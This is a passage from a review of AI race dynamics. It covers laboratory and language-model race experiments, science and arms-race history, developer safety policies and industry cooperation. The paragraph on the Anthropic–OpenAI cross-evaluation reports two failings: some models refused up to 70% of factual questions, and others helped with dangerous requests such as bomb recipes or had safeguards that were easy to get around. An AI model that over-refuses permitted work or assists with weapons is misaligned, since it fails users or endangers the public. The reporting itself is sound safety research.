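| Extra effect of each step ahead if the participant's own last choice was Unsafe | 0.448 (p = 0.016) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) |

A positive coefficient means Unsafe choices become more likely. For a participant whose own last choice was Safe, the coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

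The evidence about position in the race is weaker. After a round in which both companies chose Safe, the coefficient of −0.296 implies that falling one step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This effect is barely significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. If the participant's own last choice was Unsafe, the coefficient in the third row of the table outweighs the one in the second, so being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* therefore overstates the paper's results.

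Both patterns have weaker support under the preregistered statistical method, which accounts for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe (p = 0.057 for the rival's last choice and p = 0.064 for position). Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to choose Unsafe from the start.

Even without fear of losing, participants who fell behind might have chosen Unsafe because it pays 1.4 units more per round whatever the rival does, and it carries no risk for a company that is sure to come second. Such a company has as little to lose as the weakest developer under private information in the 2013 model.

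Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the race in their experiment is short and simple, and that its risk falls only on the player who takes it, whereas many real safety failures harm others. They caution that their main findings are exploratory and do not show that a choice in one round caused the choice in the next. All participants had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment varied the danger but not the competition. It therefore did not test their advice that policy should reduce competitive pressure, though that advice may be sensible.

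### When effort costs money

Economists began testing races in the laboratory long before AI was the subject. Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002) tests Harris and Vickers's 1987 patent-race model of the same name, which predicts that leaders work harder than followers. In the experiment, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Leaders did not gain a near-monopoly as the gap widened, and investment mostly did not change in the way the model predicted. In the working-paper version, Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

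A newer experiment, Kassab and Xie's (2025) *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, came closer to matching its theory. It adapted the race of Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues. In each round, two players chose no effort, low effort or high effort, and paid more for more effort. If both made some effort, each gained one extra point of knowledge from the other. In equilibrium, players who are level both choose high effort, while a player at least two points behind gives up and the leader finishes at low effort.

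In Kassab and Xie's experiment, players who were level worked hardest on average, leaders worked less hard, and followers worked least. Kassab and Xie set the starting positions, giving some players a lead and others a handicap. This matters because in the AI race, people who like to choose Unsafe move ahead faster, so their position partly reflects their own earlier choices. Players also invested more after a round in which they had gained knowledge from each other, so shared knowledge may speed up both competitors instead of letting them relax.

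Kassab and Xie describe two other experiments relevant to close races. Silipo (2005) let players choose whether to do research together or alone. Players who started even were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition increased research among firms that were even and reduced it among those that were behind.

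These results are compatible with the idea that laggards cut corners, because followers in patent races and AI races face different incentives. A follower in a patent race has to pay for the effort to catch up even if it loses, so it makes sense for it to ease off. A follower in the AI race earns extra income from Unsafe development and is penalized only if it wins, so it makes sense for it to hurry.

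Experiments on tournaments, in which people compete to outperform each other for a prize, fit this explanation. Fernández Domingos and Han review studies from 1987 to 2023, which found that participants often take more risks when their chance of winning is low, when risk improves their relative performance, or when the winner takes more of the prize. These responses varied with contest rules, gender and earlier results. A laggard's behaviour therefore depends on what it would lose if a gamble failed. A company that would face lawsuits for an unsafe product even if it came second has less reason to gamble than a participant in the AI race.

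### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which language models played the same two-player race. Each model played against a copy of itself and received a written description of the rules and the state of the race. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe. The figures for people leave out the first round.

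| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Each cell for a model covers only ten races, but the differences between models are large. GPT-5-nano rarely chose Unsafe at any risk level, while all three Gemini models became safer as the risk rose. Pham and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5, which chose Unsafe in 22% of its first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which did so in 33%.

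Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at low risk and almost none at high risk. If it played equally many races at each risk level, its overall Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also chose Safe nearly every time at 60% risk. It would then have switched from one equilibrium to the other between 10% and 60%, consistent with the threshold of 51.5%. Mutual safety is easier to reach against a copy, because a model that tends to choose Safe has a rival with the same tendency, whereas people had to guess what a stranger would do.

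GPT-5.4-nano was closest to people on average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues compared 760 records of play by people and models with eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records did not fit any of the eleven.

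The rival's last choice best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the gap between the companies best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. A statistical model of people's choices that used both companies' last choices, the gap, the risk level and the round number scored only 54% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, so most of the variation in how people played remains unexplained.

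### Can the models follow the game?

A language model can reply "Safe" or "Unsafe" without having worked out what either choice would do. Pham and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should check whether a model understands the game before treating its choices as strategic. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, questions about the race and scored 685 answers. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always looked up a round's payoffs correctly. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race from past moves only 37% of the time, updated that state after a new round 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17% of the time.

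Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not one of the seven models in the comparison with people, so its test results do not show whether those models understood the race. The comparison reliably records what the seven models chose under particular instructions, but it is less reliable evidence of why they made those choices.

Pham and colleagues also changed the description of the game without changing its rules. In one test, they gave the model a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice. Unsafe play rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the margins of error overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, so most of the difference developed later, as each choice altered the situation in the next round.

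In another test, Pham and colleagues replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in eight ways. Changing the story sometimes changed the rate of Unsafe play, by up to 34 percentage points, when P meant Safe, but had no effect when Q meant Safe. The choice of letter should not matter to a player that understands the game, but the model failed a comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time. Pham and colleagues also did not fully separate the effect of the letters from that of repeated runs. They therefore treat the result as a sign of sensitivity to wording and draw no conclusions from it about strategy.

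Instructions about personality had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Going from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk, as measured by the gambles, was almost uncorrelated with play (−0.015). An instruction to a model is thus a poor substitute for a person's own attitude, and race experiments that give language models a personality may mostly measure the effect of the instruction.

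### From three to five models

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five copies of the same model, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

This is weak evidence against the game-theoretic models in which extra developers increase danger. There were only ten races for each combination of language model, risk level and group size, and no matching races with two companies. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. In a round where everyone chose Safe, each company gained 0.33 units with three companies, gained nothing with four, and lost 0.2 with five. The instructions were also longer for larger groups, which may matter for language models that are sensitive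 to wording.

A company's position in these larger races had no consistent effect on how often it chose Unsafe. With no personality instruction, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When its instructions described a bold executive, the order reversed, with 63% when it was leading or tied and 50% when it was last. Pham and colleagues suggest that the reversal may occur because companies that often choose Unsafe are more likely to take the lead. GPT-5.4-nano, with no personality instruction, chose Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time in every position.

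### Intelligence Rising

Games with a fixed set of choices leave out much of what developers and governments might do, such as stealing a rival's work or signing a treaty and breaking it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that allows such moves. Teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. On each turn, a team divides its research effort between projects and takes up to two policy actions, which it can invent and keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens next. Near the end, teams may develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and a dice roll typically helps determine whether it is safe.

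The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student groups, insurers and AI companies. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

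The facilitators identified twelve recurring themes. Companies almost always raced each other when all research was public, and they often prioritized safety less internally than they claimed to governments. Research theft was among the most common events. Teams also deceived each other, for instance by signing a treaty against advancing AI capabilities and secretly continuing the work. Companies tended to side with their own country's government, and a losing country sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

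Often, more than one team reached the final technology on the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure spoiled the outcome for everyone. This resembles the extended model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which the loser's precautions also matter.

Agreements made near the end of a game usually failed, because governments were short of time or because one side broke its promise. The best results followed early recognition of the danger, years of building trust, and treaties with strict verification. These observations fit the theory that agreements are harder to sustain when AGI seems close. They also suggest that late agreements are harder partly because governments need time to negotiate, which the repeated-game models leave out.

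However, facilitated play is weak evidence about what real developers would do. The three facilitators designed the exercise, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the study with a fourth author, who led the discussions in which they compared their experiences. The facilitators had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, they relied on memory and, in some cases, reports they had written for clients. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these sources of bias and warn that the facilitators' reflections are not independent of one another.

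The rules also produced some of the recurring themes. For example, the facilitators observed that governments responded too slowly to new technology, but they had designed the exercise so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. No comparison group played under different rules, so nobody can tell how much of the racing came from the players and how much from the design. The exercise is more useful for finding moves that the mathematical models omit than for estimating how often real developers would make them.

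### Shared disasters, hidden capabilities and more people

None of these experiments lets paid participants choose how much to risk a disaster that would also harm their rivals, although such disasters are a central feature of the theory. Suppose that, in the race by Fernández Domingos and Han, a single random draw at the winner's level of risk decided whether both companies lost everything. A Safe company facing an Unsafe rival would then average 5.4 × (1 − p) instead of 5.4, while two Unsafe companies would still average 68 × (1 − p) each. Unsafe would be the better response to Unsafe at any maximum risk below 100%, so the threshold of 0.921 would disappear. A shared disaster could therefore make companies less likely to switch from Unsafe to Safe, because coming second would no longer protect them from the disaster. But people might also become more careful out of concern for the other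 player, and only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

The 2026 human experiment also left out hidden capabilities. Participants could see their rival's progress throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether knowledge of a rival makes people more careful. An experimenter could recreate the 2013 model's three information cases by giving companies random head starts and varying what they know about those head starts. The randomization would also separate the effect of being behind from the habits of people who tend to fall behind.

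Experiments on the AI race have also not yet compared groups of people of different sizes. They would have to keep the payoffs per round the same for every group size, so that participants respond to the number of rivals and not to a loss on every Safe round. The experimenter would also have to decide whether the prize stays the same or grows with the group, because in the market models the effect of adding a developer depends on what else changes when it joins.

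## Records of real races in science, weapons and AI

Scientists competing to publish a discovery face much the same choice as developers in a race model. Extra time improves the work but gives a rival a chance to finish first. Science differs from AI in many ways, but it has had thousands of races. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, keep unusually good records of theirs.

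### Twenty thousand protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. For each structure, the archive records when a team collected the data, when the team deposited the result, and standard measures of how precise the data are and how well the structure fits them. They combined three of these measures into a quality index. Their sample contains 20,434 structures from 1993 to 2018, each the first of its kind.

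In Hill and Stein's model, scientists can tell in advance which projects will bring the most recognition. More teams enter those projects, and each team hurries because it expects competition, so the most important work should be the most rushed. To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts available beforehand, such as the protein's type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared attractive projects, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unattractive ones, at the 10th.

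About 10% of the attractive projects ended in a race, in which two teams independently deposited the same structure before seeing each other's result. For unattractive projects the figure was 6%. Scientists finished the attractive projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how far structures typically lie from the average.)

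Hill and Stein tested whether attractive proteins were simply harder to solve by allowing for the size of each molecule, which shrank the difference in quality by only about a tenth. The difference also doesn't arise only because careless scientists choose attractive projects, since a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained between projects led by the same scientist.

Their best comparison is with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams tasked with solving a wide variety of structures. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have much less to gain from being first. Their work was about 0.26 standard deviations worse on attractive proteins than on unattractive ones. For other scientists, the difference was about 0.65. Hill and Stein attribute the gap of about 0.4 to competition and think this estimate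 is probably too low, since the genomics groups may compete a little too. However, these groups also have larger teams and work on simpler molecules, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

A more direct comparison found almost no difference in quality. Structures that two teams actually raced to solve took about five months less than others, but their quality was only 0.02 standard deviations lower, with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. *Race to the Bottom* describes this as a correlation with lower quality, which is too strong. But the comparison could hardly have detected an effect of competition, because scientists react to the chance of a rival, not to whether one later turns up. Projects with a 10% chance of a race and projects with a 6% chance both usually end without one.

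Hill and Stein therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with proteins from other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race, and their estimates imply that this lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate is right only if no other difference between the two groups affects quality. Human proteins are slightly simpler, which should make them easier to solve, but nobody can rule out every other difference.

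### Far less time, slightly fewer checks

An experiment gives stronger evidence that competition causes the haste. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that a rival team was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. Those told to expect a rival thought they would spend 11 months finishing the work, compared with 17 months for the others.

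The scientists also said which of six checks they would carry out before submitting a paper. Those with a likely rival scored only 3.4% lower overall, and 5% to 10% lower on the two most demanding checks, repeating the main experiment and running additional experiments. The project was imaginary, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks. Only about one in ten of those invited replied.

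Hill and Stein then asked scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, the same questions and received 8,237 replies. A likely rival shortened the expected time in every field. It lowered the score for checks in ten of the eleven groups, and nine of these results were statistically significant.

If scientists can cut a third of their schedule and still plan nearly every check, an AI company under pressure might also run all its usual safety tests but spend less time on each. Readers could then learn little about the pressure from a published list of tests.

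### Imagined rivals

How much scientists gain by hurrying depends on how much they lose by finishing second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss in 1,611 races from the same archive. The losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, so it still got 44% of the two papers' total.

Scientists greatly overestimate both the penalty for losing a race and the chance of losing one. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average expected a losing paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner. The biologists also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, while the actual rate in the archive was about 3%.

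Errors like these can make a race more dangerous, but the main race models leave them out by assuming that developers know how bad losing would be. If citations are the payoff, a loss of 21% corresponds to an enmity (e) of 0.21, and a loss of 59% to 0.59. When developers in the 2013 model have no information about capability, their safety level is inversely proportional to enmity. Scientists who believed the 59% figure would therefore take only about 36% of the precautions they would take if they knew the true figure, assuming they wouldn't take full precautions in either case.

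Some of the fear is reasonable, because losing a race affects more than one paper. Hill and Stein found that losers received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and beginners who lost received 34% fewer. Five years later, the losers were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures.

Reputation affects how the two teams divide the credit. A well-known laboratory racing an obscure one gets 65% of the citations if it wins and 54% if it loses, while the obscure laboratory gets 46% if it wins and 35% if it loses. The well-known laboratory thus gets a larger share even when it loses, but both gain the same 11 percentage points by finishing first.

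Teams that lost before depositing their own results usually did not rush to finish. They took 1.4 years longer than teams that lost after depositing, added further structures and analysis, and often built on the winner's findings. A laggard in the model of Stafford and colleagues instead makes a desperate gamble, but these teams had already lost the race and could still earn credit for a better paper. A laggard in AI would have a similar reason to slow down if it could still sell a better product after a rival's release, but not if it expected the winner to shut it out.

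### From proteins to AI

According to Hill and Stein, competition would have the same effects in another field only if researchers agreed in advance on which projects are valuable, losing had serious consequences, and more time reliably produced better work. The leading AI companies probably meet the first two conditions, since they pursue many of the same capabilities and customers. More time clearly improves some safety work, such as testing a finished system. It may help less with problems that need a new idea, since the idea could come early or not at all.

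The protein races also leave parts of the theory untested. Teams work in secret, so they cannot respond to a known capability gap. The archive shows whether a team had a rival, but not whether five rivals would make it hurry more than one would. A poor structure does little harm to the team that lost the race, whereas in most AI race models a disaster hurts everyone.

Other scientists can repair a rushed structure by solving it again. Hill and Stein found that later work closed about three quarters of the gap in quality, although the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Their middle estimate is that each repair costs $120,000, which puts total spending on repairs at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. Nobody could repair an AI catastrophe this way, which makes haste in AI more dangerous for the world but also gives developers a reason for care that structural biologists don't have.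 The studies therefore support the claim that competition leads people to hurry and do worse work, but their effect sizes do not carry over to AI.

Two remedies from science resemble proposals for AI. Hill and Stein suggest letting the first team to start a project finish it without competition, which in their model removes the reason to rush. Some journals have introduced a grace period in which they still consider papers that lost a race. This makes losing less damaging, much as lower enmity does in the 2013 model.

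### The bomb, Sputnik and the missile gap

Writers on AI races more often use examples from military history, where the stakes are closer to those in the models. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, in the working paper behind their model with luck. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, though some kept worrying until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the government put speed before safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

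They support this with Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. (They write that he said so in a letter to President Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 magazine, and Roosevelt died in 1945.) The example fits the evidence from structural biology that people overestimate their rivals. But Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the first bomb test took place in July, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why the project kept up its pace in between. The war against Japan is a more likely reason.

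The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 showed the world that the Soviet Union was ahead. Two months later, an American Vanguard rocket carrying a small satellite exploded on its launch pad. The explosion is consistent with a laggard cutting corners after learning that it is behind, but new rockets often failed in those years, with or without a rival, and nobody can observe how the launch would have gone without Sputnik.

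Sputnik also strengthened American fears of a missile gap, the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. This buildup does not contradict the 2013 model, which predicts that a leader who learns the size of its lead will take more precautions, not that it will build fewer weapons. To test that prediction, historians would have to compare how carefully the United States designed and handled its missiles before and after 1961.

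In a fourth case, anthrax escaped from a Soviet biological weapons facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people. (The working paper dates the accident to 1982.) Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists, like the Manhattan Project's scientists, gave the danger that a rival would catch up as a reason to favour performance over safety. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so if those biologists feared an American programme in the 1970s, they were racing against a country that had already stopped.

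These cases show that the mechanisms in the models can occur, but they do not test the models. Writers choose them because they contain both a race and some haste. A test would also need races in which nobody hurried and hasty projects that had no rival. The models can also fit almost any single case, because an author can attribute haste to high enmity and caution to a large lead without measuring either.

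Political scientists have studied arms races more systematically, but they have mostly asked whether these races lead to war. According to the review by Emery-Xu and colleagues, early studies found that wars were more common after rapid arms build-ups. Later studies qualified this. For example, Sample found in 1997 that the link held for most arms races, but not for those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. Bitter rivalry is the closest thing in these data to high enmity in the race models, but the finding does not contradict those models, because it concerns wars that governments started and not accidents they caused by hurrying.

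### Safety policies that mention rivals

Some AI companies state in their safety policies how rivals affect their decisions. Until 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this promise included a commitment to pause development.

Anthropic gave up this unconditional promise in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It said the change responded to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

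Anthropic's policy sets out both what the company plans to do alone and what it thinks every developer should do. For AI systems that could help expert teams make new biological weapons, it recommends that the whole industry adopt protection against theft that would probably have to withstand very well-resourced attackers, while the company itself promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. The gap between the precautions a developer wants from everyone and those it will promise on its own roughly corresponds to the effect of competition in a race model.

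This measure is imperfect. Anthropic calls its recommendations ambitious, so it might fail to meet some even without rivals. It also has a reason to blame competitors for a weaker promise, because other explanations, such as cost, would be less flattering. The policy is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic justifies its decisions but weaker evidence of what caused them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, sets out when the company will delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The last row of the table is inferred from what the other rows leave out.

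| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor has such a model or will have one soon | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the company no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
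| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but its two firm promises closely match the theory. The first resembles the leader's behaviour in the 2013 model with public information, where the leader takes more precautions when its lead is large. The second is conditional cooperation, as in a trust dilemma. The company does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the 2013 model predicts the most danger.

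Anthropic's second promise applies only if every competitor at the front has strong safeguards. One careless newcomer would therefore leave Anthropic free to proceed, even if the other competitors stayed as careful as before. The 2013 model omits this reason why the number of developers matters.

Information also has a different effect under this policy than in the 2013 model, where the race is safest when developers know nothing about capabilities. Both of Anthropic's promises to delay require evidence about competitors, so the promises don't apply without it. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this evidence. Rankings of released models help only partly, since a company may be using better ones internally. The promises would apply more often if developers let others verify their internal capabilities and safeguards.

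Under the policy, Anthropic may justify a decision partly by pointing out that other companies' systems create risks anyway. If it does so when it considers the industry's overall risk high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. These requirements don't remove the incentive to race, but they should leave a record of when the company acted on it.

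OpenAI's April 2025 update to its policy on severe risks included a clause for cases in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, provided that the overall level of risk does not increase. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

How much this condition restrains the company depends on the kind of danger. If a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster by itself, a second system with an independent 10% chance would raise the overall risk to 19%, so the condition would forbid it. But if the danger is that criminals will misuse whichever system is available, and they already have the rival's, a second one may add very little risk. Every company could make this argument in turn, and the least careful developer would then set the standard for all, as in the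 ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues described.

A clause that permits weaker safeguards is not evidence that a company has weakened them. Changes in testing can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was building more automated tests to keep up with more frequent model updates, while experts continued deeper studies. This could mean that competition is leaving less time for testing, or that better tools do the same work faster. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals between its full assessments from three months to six. This could mean less testing, though the company said the shorter interval had forced its staff to put frequent tests before thorough ones.

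### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for industry-wide restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools pacing would need.

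Such support reveals little about what a company will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a player that intends to race wants its rival to hold back. The same is true in the invented trust dilemma, where a player that races gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival also races. A company that planned to keep racing would therefore have as much reason to endorse a common slowdown as one that planned to slow down. A sacrifice would be more informative, such as letting outsiders inspect its most advanced internal systems before its rivals did the same.

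The letter's request is more likely than the endorsements to change the game, if the tools it calls for show a developer's progress to others soon enough for them to respond. The White House Accord, signed the same month, does not limit developers' pace, so in Gan's model they would keep racing.

Critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. This warning is compatible with the case for pacing. For example, a costly licence that kept out new developers would raise the leaders' profits, but it would also reduce the disaster risk in the market models, where fewer developers generally means less danger. Nobody can therefore infer a company's motive from its support for regulation alone.

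The details of a company's proposal are better evidence of its motives. A company that mainly wanted protection from competition would prefer rules that burden newcomers and small firms, while one that mainly feared a race would accept rules that restrict the leaders most. In its February policy, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all the relevant frontier developers and try to avoid creating unnecessary work for smaller ones. This counts somewhat against protection as the main motive, although the recommendation places no burden on the company until a government acts on it.

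### How to recognize competitive pressure

Developers compete hardest over the most advanced AI systems, which are probably also the hardest to test. If these systems have more faults than others, haste or complexity may be the cause. Hill and Stein faced the same problem with attractive proteins, and their methods suggest what to look for in AI. The table lists observations that would help separate competitive pressure from other causes.

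| Event | Expected under competitive pressure | Expected from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing takes less time | The time falls most when a rival is about to release a system | The time falls steadily as tools improve, whatever rivals do |
| A company drops a safeguard | It does so after a rival releases a system without one | It does so after finding that the safeguard doesn't work |
| A company ends a pause | It resumes when a rival catches up | It resumes when it meets a safety condition that it set in advance |
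| New systems have more faults | Faults are more common where rivals are close than in equally complex systems without close rivals | Faults are equally common in both |

A pause by itself is weak evidence for or against the models, because most of them allow for some restraint. A company might also pause because of an accident, a lawsuit or a shortage of chips. A pause would be most informative if the company continued it after a rival overtook it, because a developer that cared mainly about winning would not do this.

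Unexpected events would help researchers separate the effects of the number of developers, the capability gap and information. If a competitor shut down and nobody bought its chips, researchers could observe how the others responded to having one fewer rival. An unexpectedly strong release would change the gap that companies believe exists. If a company revealed the capability of an internal system it had been using for months, its rivals' information would change while the gap stayed the same. In each case, researchers could compare how long companies tested their systems before and after the event.

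To do this, they would need to know when each company began and finished its tests, and what its managers believed about their rivals at the time. Release dates alone are not enough, because a company may hold back a finished system for commercial reasons. The managers' beliefs matter because scientists in the protein races hurried to avoid losses they greatly overestimated.

Even with complete records, small effects of competition on AI safety would be hard to detect. Structural biologists deposited thousands of comparable structures, while a few AI companies release a limited number of advanced systems, each different from the last. If competition reduced the number of safety checks by only 3.4%, as in the survey of structural biologists, researchers probably could not distinguish this from ordinary variation. A large effect, such as a one-third cut in testing time whenever a rival was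 close, would be much easier to find.

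## Forms of collaboration the models leave out

Most race models describe separate teams with fixed aims. A few include formal pacts or profit-sharing, but otherwise the teams affect one another only through the prize and the disaster. Real AI developers also test each other's systems, warn each other of attacks, admit the same inspectors, buy from the same suppliers and hire each other's staff. Some of these links only change the value of a parameter, such as enmity or the capability gap. Others change what players can see or do, and may reverse a model's result.

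### Testing a rival's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its safety filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, which relied mainly on simulated situations designed to draw out harmful behaviour. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as recipes for improvised bombs. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, and that their safeguards were easier to get around than those of o3 and o4-mini.

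Bowman and colleagues argue that companies develop blind spots because they do much of this testing privately and publish it late or never. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, although some tests covered situations it had not focused on, such as whistleblowing. The exercise took place after the models' release, so it could not affect how careful the developers were before finishing, which is the decision race models describe.

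Earlier tests could have affected that decision, but the direction of the effect depends on what the companies share, as in the invented game. In the 2013 model with public information, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 result in a safety level of 0.6 for the leader and a disaster risk of 40%. If shared testing tools reduce the speed lost to precautions by a quarter, the runner-up must drop more of its precautions to close the same gap, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%.

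Suppose instead that the companies share a fix that prevents a fifth of the disasters that skipping precautions would cause, without slowing anyone down. A reckless win is now worth more, so the runner-up is more willing to overtake, and the leader has to cut its precautions to 0.35 to stay ahead. Its system works with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48, so the risk of disaster rises to 52%. In this example, a shared fix makes the race safer only if it prevents more than about 43% of those disasters.

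Anthropic has been releasing some of its testing tools for other developers to use, which is closer to the first case. Joint testing may also build trust, since each company lets a rival publish its faults, but it does not end the rivalry. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a short summary of a trade-press article, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

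### Warnings between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

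The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and that this has helped them make their systems safer, but it does not quantify the improvement. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how anyone would enforce it. The commenter also expects companies to share sensitive safety research more readily with one another than with the public.

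If members obey the limits on use, these warnings make both leaders and laggards safer and leave the capability gap unchanged. This is most valuable if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. But rivals learn from a warning about a dangerous capability that the capability is within reach, and they can't forget this when they plan their next models. The Forum doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer, although it plans to bring in other frontier companies.

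### Evaluators inside the companies

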